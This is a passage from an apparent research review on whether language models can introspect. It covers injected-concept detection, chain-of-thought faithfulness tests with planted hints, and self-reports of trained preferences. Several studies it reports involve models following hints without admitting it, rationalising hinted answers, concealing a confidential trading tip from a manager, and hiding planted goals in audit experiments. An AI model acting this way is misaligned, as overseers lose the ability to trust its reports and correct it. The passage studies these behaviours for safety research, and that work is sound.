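If the premises are true, success on Lindsey's test does not establish introspection. Singh and colleagues add that even a model that could distinguish injections from prompts might be using a different simple cue for each. They would be more impressed by a signal that responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, but not to activations that were large for ordinary reasons, and that the model used to hedge or correct its work.

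The first premise is the most open to dispute. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that, according to some philosophical views, people know their own minds through the same inferences they use to understand others, with no inner monitor. Philosophers also disagree about when one state represents another, so it may be hard to tell whether a given mechanism meets the requirement.

A developer can also reply that the requirement is unnecessary for validating reports. A smoke alarm does not represent smoke as smoke, but people rely on it because they know how often it sounds with and without a fire. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change through an internal route and does not directly translate it into words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only "intervention reporting".

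This is a good reply for any report that researchers have tested directly. Singh's experiment still matters, because anyone relying on a report also needs to know what can trigger it falsely. Second-order representation would also matter for states nobody has tested. A mechanism that represented the model's own states in general might work for its goals as well as for planted words, but one that responds to large activations would probably be useless for goals.

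### How the detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. They found that the model answers no by default, and that components they call gates maintain this answer. A very large number of earlier components each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance, and together they reduce the gates' activity, which allows the model to answer yes. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model could still often name the concept when they supplied the "yes", so detecting and naming seem to rely on largely separate mechanisms.

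Macar and colleagues also tested whether some patterns cause detections only because they happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If one such direction explained all the detections, a pattern and its opposite could not both cause one. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the difference between the two patterns and the reverse of that difference both caused a detection 23.3% of the time.

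The default "no" comes from training. Before its developers turned it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training, false alarms nearly disappeared after the stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Further training on the better replies alone did not have this effect, nor did training on pairs with shuffled labels. None of this training was designed to teach the model to detect injections.

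Training also seems to make models deny detecting injected concepts more than they need to. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A small trained addition to the activations raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms.

Zou and colleagues found a similar split in their three smaller models among attention heads, the components that move information between words. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected where it reported the change. When the researchers combined the "whether" signals from an injection at one word with the "where" signals from an injection at another, the models named the second word on about 38–40% of trials and the first on 3–5%.

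Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that switching off whole layers of attention heads made little difference. The results may differ because the tasks do. To point to a word, the model must carry information from that word to its answer, but it can say yes without tracking where the disturbance occurred. Both studies describe real internal routes from a disturbance to a report, but neither finds a component that clearly represents "a thought of mine about bread". Both mechanisms are also consistent with a general detector of irregularities.

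### A reassessment after a year

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a review published for the research organisation Eleos AI on 4 December 2026, repeats the main experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined the relationship between accurate answers and models' habit of denying that they have mental states, and tested how much explanations other than introspection could account for. He calls the overall results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other explanations generally undermine the case for introspection.

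This conclusion assumes that current training is not likely to produce introspection, so anyone who claims to have found it has more to prove. Someone who thought introspection would be useful to a model, and therefore likely to develop, could read the same results more favourably. Shiller also notes that the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their own developers can test. Since open models show similar behaviour for what may be reasons other than introspection, he argues that researchers with access to the strongest models now have to show that those models are different.

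### From a planted word to a goal

Even a mechanism that reliably detects planted words might not detect a model's goals. "Bread" stands out because it is unrelated to the conversation, and the mechanisms found so far respond to departures from normal activity. A goal acquired in training is part of the model's normal activity, so a mechanism of this kind could miss it.

Accurate content also matters more when a model reports a goal than when it reports that something is unusual. A warning that something is unusual can be useful even if the model guesses every time that the concept is "apple". But a model that can detect only that it has a goal, and fills in the rest with something common and pleasant, will say that it wants to be helpful regardless of what its goal is.

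Reporting a reason requires even more, because the model has to identify a state and also recognise that it affected a decision. In Lindsey's experiment, the model makes no decision that the injected word could affect. An experimenter could instead ask the model to choose between two flats and inject a consideration, such as price, at a strength that changes only some of its choices. If the model named price as its reason only when the injection had changed its choice, it would be reporting an influence, whereas if it named price after every injection, it would be reporting only that the concept was present.

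One study suggests that models may do badly when the injected state bears on their current task. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers took the activations of a model preparing to write about one subject and injected them when the user had asked for a haiku about another. They tested six reasoning models on eight pairs of subjects, with and without warnings. Models defended the injected belief about what the user had asked for and made up support for it, even though the real request was in the conversation.

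## Thinking aloud and written chains of thought

Psychologists call it thinking aloud when a person says her thoughts while she works on a problem, instead of stopping at a beep to report them or explaining a choice afterwards. Many language models seem to do something similar when they write a chain of thought before answering, and developers read these chains for signs of bad reasoning or bad intentions.

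### What people can say while they think

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the standard theory of thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, assume that people can directly report only what they are attending to, which they hold in a small short-term memory. They distinguish three levels of report by how much work comes between the thought and the words:

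- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person simply says it.
- At Level 2, she has to put something non-verbal into words, such as the position of a puzzle piece.
- At Level 3, she does something further with the thought, such as giving her reasons or picking out only thoughts of a certain kind.

The theory predicts that Level 1 reports leave the thinking unchanged and that Level 2 reports may slow it down. Only Level 3 reports should change the course of the thinking, because giving a reason may require someone to think of things she otherwise wouldn't have.

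Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give typical fragments of what people say while multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". These fit the method that schools teach. Since 4 × 6 = 24, the person keeps the 4 and carries the 2. Then 4 × 3 + 2 = 14, which makes 144, and adding 20 × 36 = 720 gives 864. Someone who worked out 25 × 36 = 900 and subtracted 36 would have no reason to say "fourteen". Researchers can therefore list the possible methods in advance and see which one a person's words fit.

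The fragments leave out a lot, including how the person knew that 4 × 6 is 24. If the experimenter asked her to explain herself, she would give a tidier account, and she might also switch to a more orderly method that is easier to explain.

In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about equally many problems, but the group that thought aloud took about 50% longer. Giving reasons, by contrast, improved performance in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. People who had to state a reason for each move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards. A follow-up found the same reduction in moves when people gave the reasons only in their heads, so the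 improvement seems to have come from searching for reasons rather than from talking.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked silently. All the procedures tended to lengthen the task.

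Thinking aloud could help with some tasks and harm others even if its average effect on performance is near zero, and some experiments have found that it changes accuracy, for example in simple addition. Unchanged performance shows that talking did not disturb the thinking, but not that the words describe the thinking well.

Ericsson and Simon accept the main objection to thinking aloud, which is that people cannot voice what never reaches their attention. They say that with practice, people stop passing the intermediate steps of a task through short-term memory, and that recognising something familiar leaves only the result there. They explain Nisbett and Wilson's findings in the same way, since people who had never attended to an influence could only guess at it. If the shoppers had thought aloud while comparing the stockings, they would probably have talked about the fabric and not about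 position, so everything they said could have been true but still left out the cause of their choice.

### Text that does the computing

A chain of thought can look like a think-aloud protocol, with false starts and corrections, but a model can also use the text to work out its answer. A person can usually multiply 24 by 36 in silence. A model that has to answer at once gets a single pass through its layers to produce the next token. If it first writes "144" (24 × 6), it can use that number in later passes, much as people use pencil and paper. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the view of Levy and colleagues that a chain is best considered an "externalized computational state" rather than an object that communicates information.

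Ericsson and Simon asked whether talking disturbs thinking that would have happened anyway. A model working on a hard problem may have no equivalent silent thinking to disturb. Their point about missing causes still applies, because a chain of thought can be necessary to an answer and still omit what decided it. Suppose a model scores two loan applicants and needs the written figures to add up the totals. If one applicant's postcode led the model to use a harsher scoring rule, the chain could contain every sum and never mention the postcode.

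A chain of thought can also be unnecessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept generating reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether chains of thought leave out a deciding influence by deliberately introducing one. Chua and Evans (2025) illustrate the method in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* with a question that asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash.

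1. The model answers the question without a hint and correctly picks "Mississippian".
2. The researchers ask again, adding only that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam".
3. If the model now picks "Hohokam", they count the hint as having changed its answer.
4. A second language model reads the chain and judges whether it says that the hint influenced the answer.

In one chain of thought, the model might write that Mississippian seems to fit best but that the professor's choice deserves respect. In another, it might simply assert that the Hohokam built temple mounds, which is a confabulated reason. The same model can answer both versions of the question, unlike the readers in the job-applicant experiment.

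Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using hints such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the first option was always correct. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

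### Three rates

The percentage of acknowledged hints is not enough to judge a model's reports, because a model that credited the professor in every answer would score 100%. The results Chua and Evans published for two models let us work out what happens in 1,000 questions with the professor hint.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The hint changed the answer | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
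| The chain credited the hint when it had changed the answer | 83 of 140 (59%) | 41 of 60 (68%) |
| The chain credited the hint when it had not changed the answer | 49 of 860 (6%) | 127 of 940 (14%) |

Gemini does better than DeepSeek-R1 on the second rate, but its chains were less often right when they credited the professor. The hint had changed the answer in only 41 of Gemini's 168 such cases (24%), compared with 63% for DeepSeek-R1. If the statements were unrelated to the hint's real effect, the second and third rates would be equal. The large gap between them in both models shows that the statements carry information about that effect.

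These counts are approximate. Both models changed just over 1% of their answers when the researchers added only a neutral phrase, so a few of the 60 changes may have happened by chance. Some of the 127 apparently false statements may be partly true, because the professor's opinion could have made Gemini surer of an answer it would have given anyway.

The second rate also depends heavily on the hint and the judge. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 39% in Chen's study, 59% in Chua and Evans's test with the professor hint, and 75% in Young's study. Young's study used more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgment. In another of Chua and Evans's tests, the model never acknowledged giving in to the question "Are you sure?".

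Young tested 12 open models and collected 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. One judge found that 69.7% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, while a combination of keywords and other judges put the figure at 82.6%. By the single judge's count, models acknowledged 79% of hints said to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that falsely claimed the model had chosen that answer before.

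Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. The gap need not involve concealment, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgments.

### Newer models and harder hints

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran the test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used hard science questions that each model could usually answer, and placed a wrong answer as a hint in a block of data above the question. For every model, the rate of following hints without acknowledging them was higher than the rate of choosing the same wrong answer by chance. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points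 for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it left them unmentioned.

The researchers then disguised the hint as a calculation. For example, it might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C. The rate at which most models followed the hint without acknowledging it fell almost to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but its chains of thought nearly always showed the calculation. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, whose rate of unacknowledged following remained 17 points above chance, though on a different kind of disguised hint.

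This supports an earlier argument by Emmons and colleagues that a model has to write down any influence that it cannot process in a single pass. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead have been less willing to follow a hint once they had to work it out. They also found that models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it silently. If writing it out is only a habit, later training could remove it.

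The result is more reassuring about elaborate plans than about simple motives. A model that has to work out how to mislead someone will probably leave traces of that reasoning. But a wish to please the user may need no such reasoning, and could influence an answer the way a plainly stated hint does.

Hints can also be less direct than in these tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's outlook, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and asked questions on topics such as a vote on resettling refugees. The information was a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in content retrieved by a software tool. The researchers looked for chains of thought that included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, since a mention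 of the user's views alone would not reveal one.

Among answers that matched the user's outlook, every model stated such a decision less often when the information came from a tool than from a message, and less often when the model had to infer the outlook. Telling models to say how each source had shaped their answer narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In some cases, a model may have stated no such decision because it made none. The researchers counted only cases where the model had been noncommittal without the information, but an answer could still match the user's side by coincidence.

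### Leaving something out and making something up

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, since any short text must leave out most of what a network computes. As evidence, they sampled many chains for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more chains hardly raised this chance.

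The distinction is sound, but this measure makes chains look more informative than they are. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a user normally sees only one chain. And if a chain gives a false reason in place of the hint, as in the Hohokam example, it is inaccurate as well as incomplete.

Other tests measure whether the answer depends on the chain at all. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had not mentioned a hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. Those chains contributed to the answer even though they did not mention the hint.

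A step may have mattered even if cutting it changes nothing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the researchers learned little from deleting or altering single steps. They attribute this to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from the remaining steps. An edited chain may also contain text that the model would never have written. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model writes new continuations from different points in its own chain. This can show whether a hint acts early, late or by gradually biasing the whole argument.

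Whether a chain of thought influences an answer is a separate question from whether it names the answer's cause. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found this by tracking, over the course of the chain, models' confidence in the answer suggested by a hint. In some small models trained on the output of a larger one, confidence rose along chains that never mentioned the hint. In QwQ-32B, confidence was high throughout, even when the chain acknowledged the hint. Those QwQ-32B chains that acknowledged the hint are the better self-reports, although removing them would probably not change the answers.

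### Reasoning before the answer and explaining it afterwards

Claude claimed to have carried the 1 only after giving its answer, when someone asked for an explanation, so the claim was not a chain of thought. Ericsson and Simon treat such reports as a separate kind of evidence. If a researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. If the person mentions trying to get X without being asked, the remark is much harder to explain unless they had that subgoal. For the same reason, an unprompted mention of the professor in a chain of thought is better evidence than a "yes" to a later question about whether the professor mattered.

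Steps that work out an answer can look identical to steps that justify an answer already chosen. To study the difference, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) asked models either to solve a problem step by step or to write convincing steps towards an answer they had been given. In ordinary use, nobody labels which kind of text a model has written, and a chain that comes before the answer can still be a justification for it.

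Dhoot and colleagues saw this when they compared versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of its training. After training on example answers, the model often reached the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint and openly switched to the hinted answer. After further training on pairs of better and worse replies, it followed fewer hints, but the share of followed hints that it did not acknowledge rose from 43% to 57%. It tended instead to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer, then present that answer as its own.

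Training on people's preferences might encourage this if people prefer a confident argument to an admission that the model followed a hint. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, and it usually preferred the one that did not credit the hint. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the systems that developers use to score responses in training.

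### Causes a tester can change

A tester can use the hint experiment to check any stated cause that she can vary while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If a model recommends one of two laptops and writes that battery life decided it, she can swap the two battery figures. If the recommendation stays the same, battery life did not decide it. She can then swap the prices, the brand names or the order of the laptops to look for a cause that the chain of thought left out, though she will find only causes she thinks to test.

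Suppose the model adds that it chose the laptop because it wants to save the user money. That goal isn't written in the prompt, so the tester can't delete it. She can raise the laptop's price and see whether the model changes its recommendation, but a model that wanted only the user's approval might change it too. To check the statement the way she would check a hint, she would have to change what the model wants and ask again.

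## Reports of preferences a model was trained to have

Researchers can use fine-tuning to change a model's preferences and then ask the model to report them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hundreds of precise, randomly drawn preferences and tested whether the models could state them.

The researchers gave each of 100 characters one kind of thing to choose between. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five numerical attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute, and worked out which options those weights favoured. They then fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. Each example gave the two options and the preferred one, but never the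 weights.

Afterwards, each model made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked it to imagine making such a choice and to state how heavily it weighted each attribute, without saying which option it chose.

Because the weights were random, the model could not rely on common sense to guess them. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ones, so a model that relied on what people usually want would be wrong as often as right. The separate conversations kept the model from inferring its preferences from its earlier choices. If it could see that it had picked the smaller flat 40 times out of 50, it could infer the preference just as any other reader could.

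### Buying a washing machine

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use the same design, and one of their characters is Gregor Samsa, from Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, who chooses washing machines. Suppose he cares about three attributes instead of five, and each runs from 0 for the lowest value available to 1 for the highest. His hidden weights make a machine's score

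100 × noise + 40 × price − 60 × capacity

so he likes loud, expensive, small machines. In his first choice, machine A has noise 0.8, price 0.5 and capacity 0.5, and scores 80 + 20 − 30 = 70. Machine B has 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, and scores 30 + 36 − 12 = 54. He takes A. In his second choice, A has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, and scores 60 + 8 − 54 = 14, while B has 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and scores 40 + 24 − 18 = 46. This time he takes B, the quieter machine, because A is so large and cheap.

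Two choices are not enough to reveal the weights, but dozens narrow them down. The researchers use logistic regression, which assumes that

log-odds of choosing A = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

where each d is A's value minus B's on one attribute. It finds the weights w that best fit the model's choices. After rescaling, the results might look like this:

| Attribute | Hidden weight | Weight recovered from choices | Reported weight |
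|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +100 | +100 | +70 |
| Price | +40 | +25 | −10 |
| Capacity | −60 | −65 | −30 |

To correlate the last two columns, we subtract each column's average (20 and 10), multiply the results row by row and sum them, which gives 8,100. Dividing by √(13,650 × 5,600), which measures how spread out the two columns are, gives 0.93. The correlation is high even though the model reports the wrong sign for price, because it depends on the overall pattern and not on each number being right. A common-sense report of −80, −70 and +50, which favours quiet, cheap, large machines, would score −0.92. The same report would score well for a character with the opposite tastes, so the scores of such guesses would average out near zero over many random characters.

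### How well the models did

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights with weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used with weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used with the original model's report | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used with weights reported, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is a control for common sense that remained after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not instil the random weights perfectly, so a model might still have favoured high ceilings and correctly guessed that it did. But when the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the answers were almost unrelated to the weights that the fine-tuned models used.

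For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on the correct weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the halves. The correlations lie within the range Morris and colleagues found in people, where study averages ran from 0.57 to 0.86.

Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they note that the privileged access it shows is limited. An outsider who can give the model enough choices can estimate the weights from its answers, as the researchers did, without asking the model to report them. The reports offer an advantage only over an observer who sees a single conversation.

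Training the models to report their preferences also improved their reports of preferences that nobody had trained into them. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean picking a breakfast cereal, based on what they already assumed about each character. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

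This matters most to anyone who wants to question an ordinary model, but the controls are weaker here. The weights were no longer random, so common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. Researchers asked each model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without explaining that a negative number meant preferring less of it. A model that always picks the cheaper cereal might at first answer +80, meaning that price matters a lot, and then learn from the examples to write −80. Its score would improve even though it had learned nothing about itself. To measure this effect, researchers could give a second model the same training and have it report on the first model's preferences.

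Two other studies give reasons for caution. In *The Quine Test* (2026), ten models described themselves in 100 to 2,000 words, and other models read the descriptions before facing the same 110 choices. On average, the descriptions did not enable the readers to choose as the models that wrote them did. This test is harder than listing five weights, because a general self-description may leave out what a particular choice depends on. In *Strangers to Themselves*, training models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so a prediction could be right about the model before training but no longer right afterwards.

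### Comparing how a model decides and how it reports

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected. Learning Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models what to say about Macbeth. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes the general problem that training can change a preference and the report of it by separate routes. The two then match, but the report isn't grounded in the preference, so it would stay the same if something later changed the preference alone.

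*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a simple case that may work this way. Researchers trained a small model to answer questions with arbitrary words. It then became better at predicting its own first word, though they had not trained it to make predictions. But they allowed only the 50 words used in training as answers, so a model that gave its trained answer instead of making a prediction would also have been right.

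Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for a shared cause inside an open model, Qwen3-32B. They left the original network unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on the characters' choices. They did not train the model to report anything. At an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, the weights the model used in its choices correlated 0.82 with the hidden weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. At a later checkpoint, the first correlation had risen slightly, to 0.92, and the second had risen to 0.83.

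The researchers think the difference lies in where the adapter stores the preferences. A preference stored in a late layer can still influence a choice between A and B, but it may come too late for the layers that put facts into words to use it. When the researchers removed the adapter's layers in turn, they found that the later checkpoint relied on layers five or six places earlier than the early checkpoint did. Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, but training only the late layers did not.

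The researchers then designed a test of grounding that does not require anyone to read the report:

1. They froze both checkpoints and trained a much smaller adapter on top of each, using the same new character's choices. They kept pairs in which both versions chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately.
2. They turned each small adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the choice.
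3. They did the same for the numbers in the report.
4. They compared the two lists of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and about 0 if the lists are unrelated.

For example, if three components contribute 4, 1 and 0 to the choice and 3, 2 and 0 to the report, the similarity is 0.94. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 4 to the report, the similarity is 0.06.

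Over 32 pairs, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (95% interval for the difference 0.16 to 0.36). As a check, the researchers ranked the adapter's parts by their contribution to one task, switched on only the top ones and ran the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. Shared parts are better evidence of grounding than a matching report, because changing them should alter both the choice and the report.

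The test separates groups of models better than it classifies individual models. The two groups' scores had standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If the scores in each group were roughly normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.18 would misclassify about 27% of the accurate reporters and 16% of the inaccurate ones. Some of the accurate reporters with low scores may be what the researchers call correct confabulators, models whose reports of their weights are correct but ungrounded.

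Every accurate reporter was also built on the later checkpoint, so the gap might reflect some other effect of longer training. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint. Similarity correlated with accuracy there too, but only at 0.20 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.38).

The test has so far covered only small adapters in one model family, with preferences that are weighted sums of five attributes. A goal such as "be honest unless it would hurt someone" is not a weighted sum, and a model may have acquired it from many kinds of training at once. Gemma models gave partly different results. One of them also stored preferences earlier when it reported them accurately, but its reports did not lag behind its choices during training.

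### Models that describe their learned habits

Plunkett's design grew out of work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to have broad habits and then asked the models about those habits. In one experiment, a model learned to prefer gambles to safe options from examples that never labelled an option as risky, and it could later describe itself as risk-seeking. In two other experiments, the habits were writing insecure code and steering a conversation so that the user said a secret word.

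Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three with very small adapters in a single layer. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the models' training 100% of the time for risk, 85% for code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations was enough to produce both the risky choices and the matching self-description. Many of the words closest to the pattern for safe choices related to caution or reduction. Lindsey takes this as a sign that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But as with Martorell's happiness ratings, the pattern may simply affect everything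 the model writes, including what it writes about itself. Plunkett's results are harder to explain this way, because a general push towards one concept would not enable a model to report that Macbeth likes low ceilings and Thor likes noisy refrigerators.

Models' descriptions of their own habits can also fail completely. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six such sets and asked each model whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a harmful one. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the harmful description 96–100% of the time, and they did give harmful answers. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice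 and bad legal advice chose the well-behaved description every time. Yet with ten attempts at each test question, the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the security model to 97% and the legal model to 92%.

The correct answers may not have required access to anything internal either. A model that has learned to act like a malicious character can describe itself as that character would. If that is what happened, the other three models learned the character's behavior but not how the character describes itself.

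### Stored facts and observed decisions

Even a grounded report of a preference need not come from observing a decision. A shopper can use the same list to fill her trolley and to tell a friend what she is buying. Her answer depends on the list, not on watching herself shop. Singh and colleagues point out that Plunkett's models could likewise be recalling a stored fact about their preferences. The models were also answering as Macbeth, and they may have learned about his liking for low ceilings the way they learn facts about anyone else. If they did equally well when asked what Macbeth wants, without having to imagine being him, that would support this explanation.

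A stored fact about a goal may be a good enough basis for a model's report of it. Because a goal lasts, the stored fact is useful if it is correct and changes when the goal does, provided the model isn't disposed to deny having the goal.

A report of reasoning describes one occasion, and a stored fact about the model's preferences can't show that this occasion was unusual. Suppose the washing-machine model picks a quiet machine only because the prompt listed it first. If its explanation draws on its stored attribute weights, it will falsely attribute the choice to the machine's price or size. Plunkett's experiment could not have detected this error, because it compared the average of ten reports with weights estimated from 50 choices.

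Stored facts about goals have weaknesses too. Morris and Plunkett warn that they may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot supply a fact for every context. Stored facts can also fail to match the model's behaviour. At Atkinson's early checkpoint, the model had learned to choose as the characters would but could not yet report what they wanted.

A model's self-report can also change more than its behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 harmful by training them on wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained them on correct answers. They did the same with insecure code, then secure code. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with how harmful their answers were.

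But in the trivia models, retraining lowered average harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not directly comparable, since harmfulness was based on the worst of ten answers. Still, self-ratings fell in all three trivia models, but only the largest returned almost to its original behaviour. A developer who asked the smaller models whether the retraining had worked would have got an overly favourable answer.

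## Asking models about hidden goals

The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained had no reason to hide the preferences they learned, such as Macbeth's preference for low ceilings. But a model might have a reason to hide a goal that its developers would want to remove, so it could know its goal and deny having it. Researchers who study human introspection mostly avoid this problem rather than solve it. Hurlburt, for example, chooses participants who want to be accurate.

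Models sometimes withhold things they know. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents knew that one person did not want to work with a colleague. The share of agents that disclosed this was 71% when their instructions did not mention confidentiality, 29% when they were told not to disclose personal information, and 1% under a stricter instruction. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model traded shares on a confidential tip and was then asked whether it had received non-public information. The preference for concealing the tip was stronger when the model's manager did not know about it, by 33 percentage points in a Gemma model and 13 in a Qwen model. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers framed the scenario, but the manager's knowledge should make no difference to a model that had merely lost track of the tip.

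To report a goal correctly, a model must have information about the goal that it can put into words, and it must be willing to report it. A false denial doesn't show which condition is missing.

### Planting a goal

Researchers can score a model's reports of hidden goals only if they know what the goals are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a goal and trained it not to admit having the goal. The goal was to exploit any biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The model also exploited biases it had not encountered in training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving count this among the strongest evidence that a model really holds a goal that researchers planted in it.

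Other researchers then built an open copy from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on invented documents about the biases and on examples of a model exploiting them, then trained it further to suppress disclosure. The biases are fictional, so someone who knows only how real models behave could not guess them. One is a supposed preference for answers that give the populations of countries in brackets.

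*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that behaved this way. When the researchers told the models that they were PRISM-4 and asked about hidden behaviours, the models often confessed readily. The researchers then collected questions that had produced confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the models on the questions and rewritten answers. This made confessions much rarer, but the behaviours remained.

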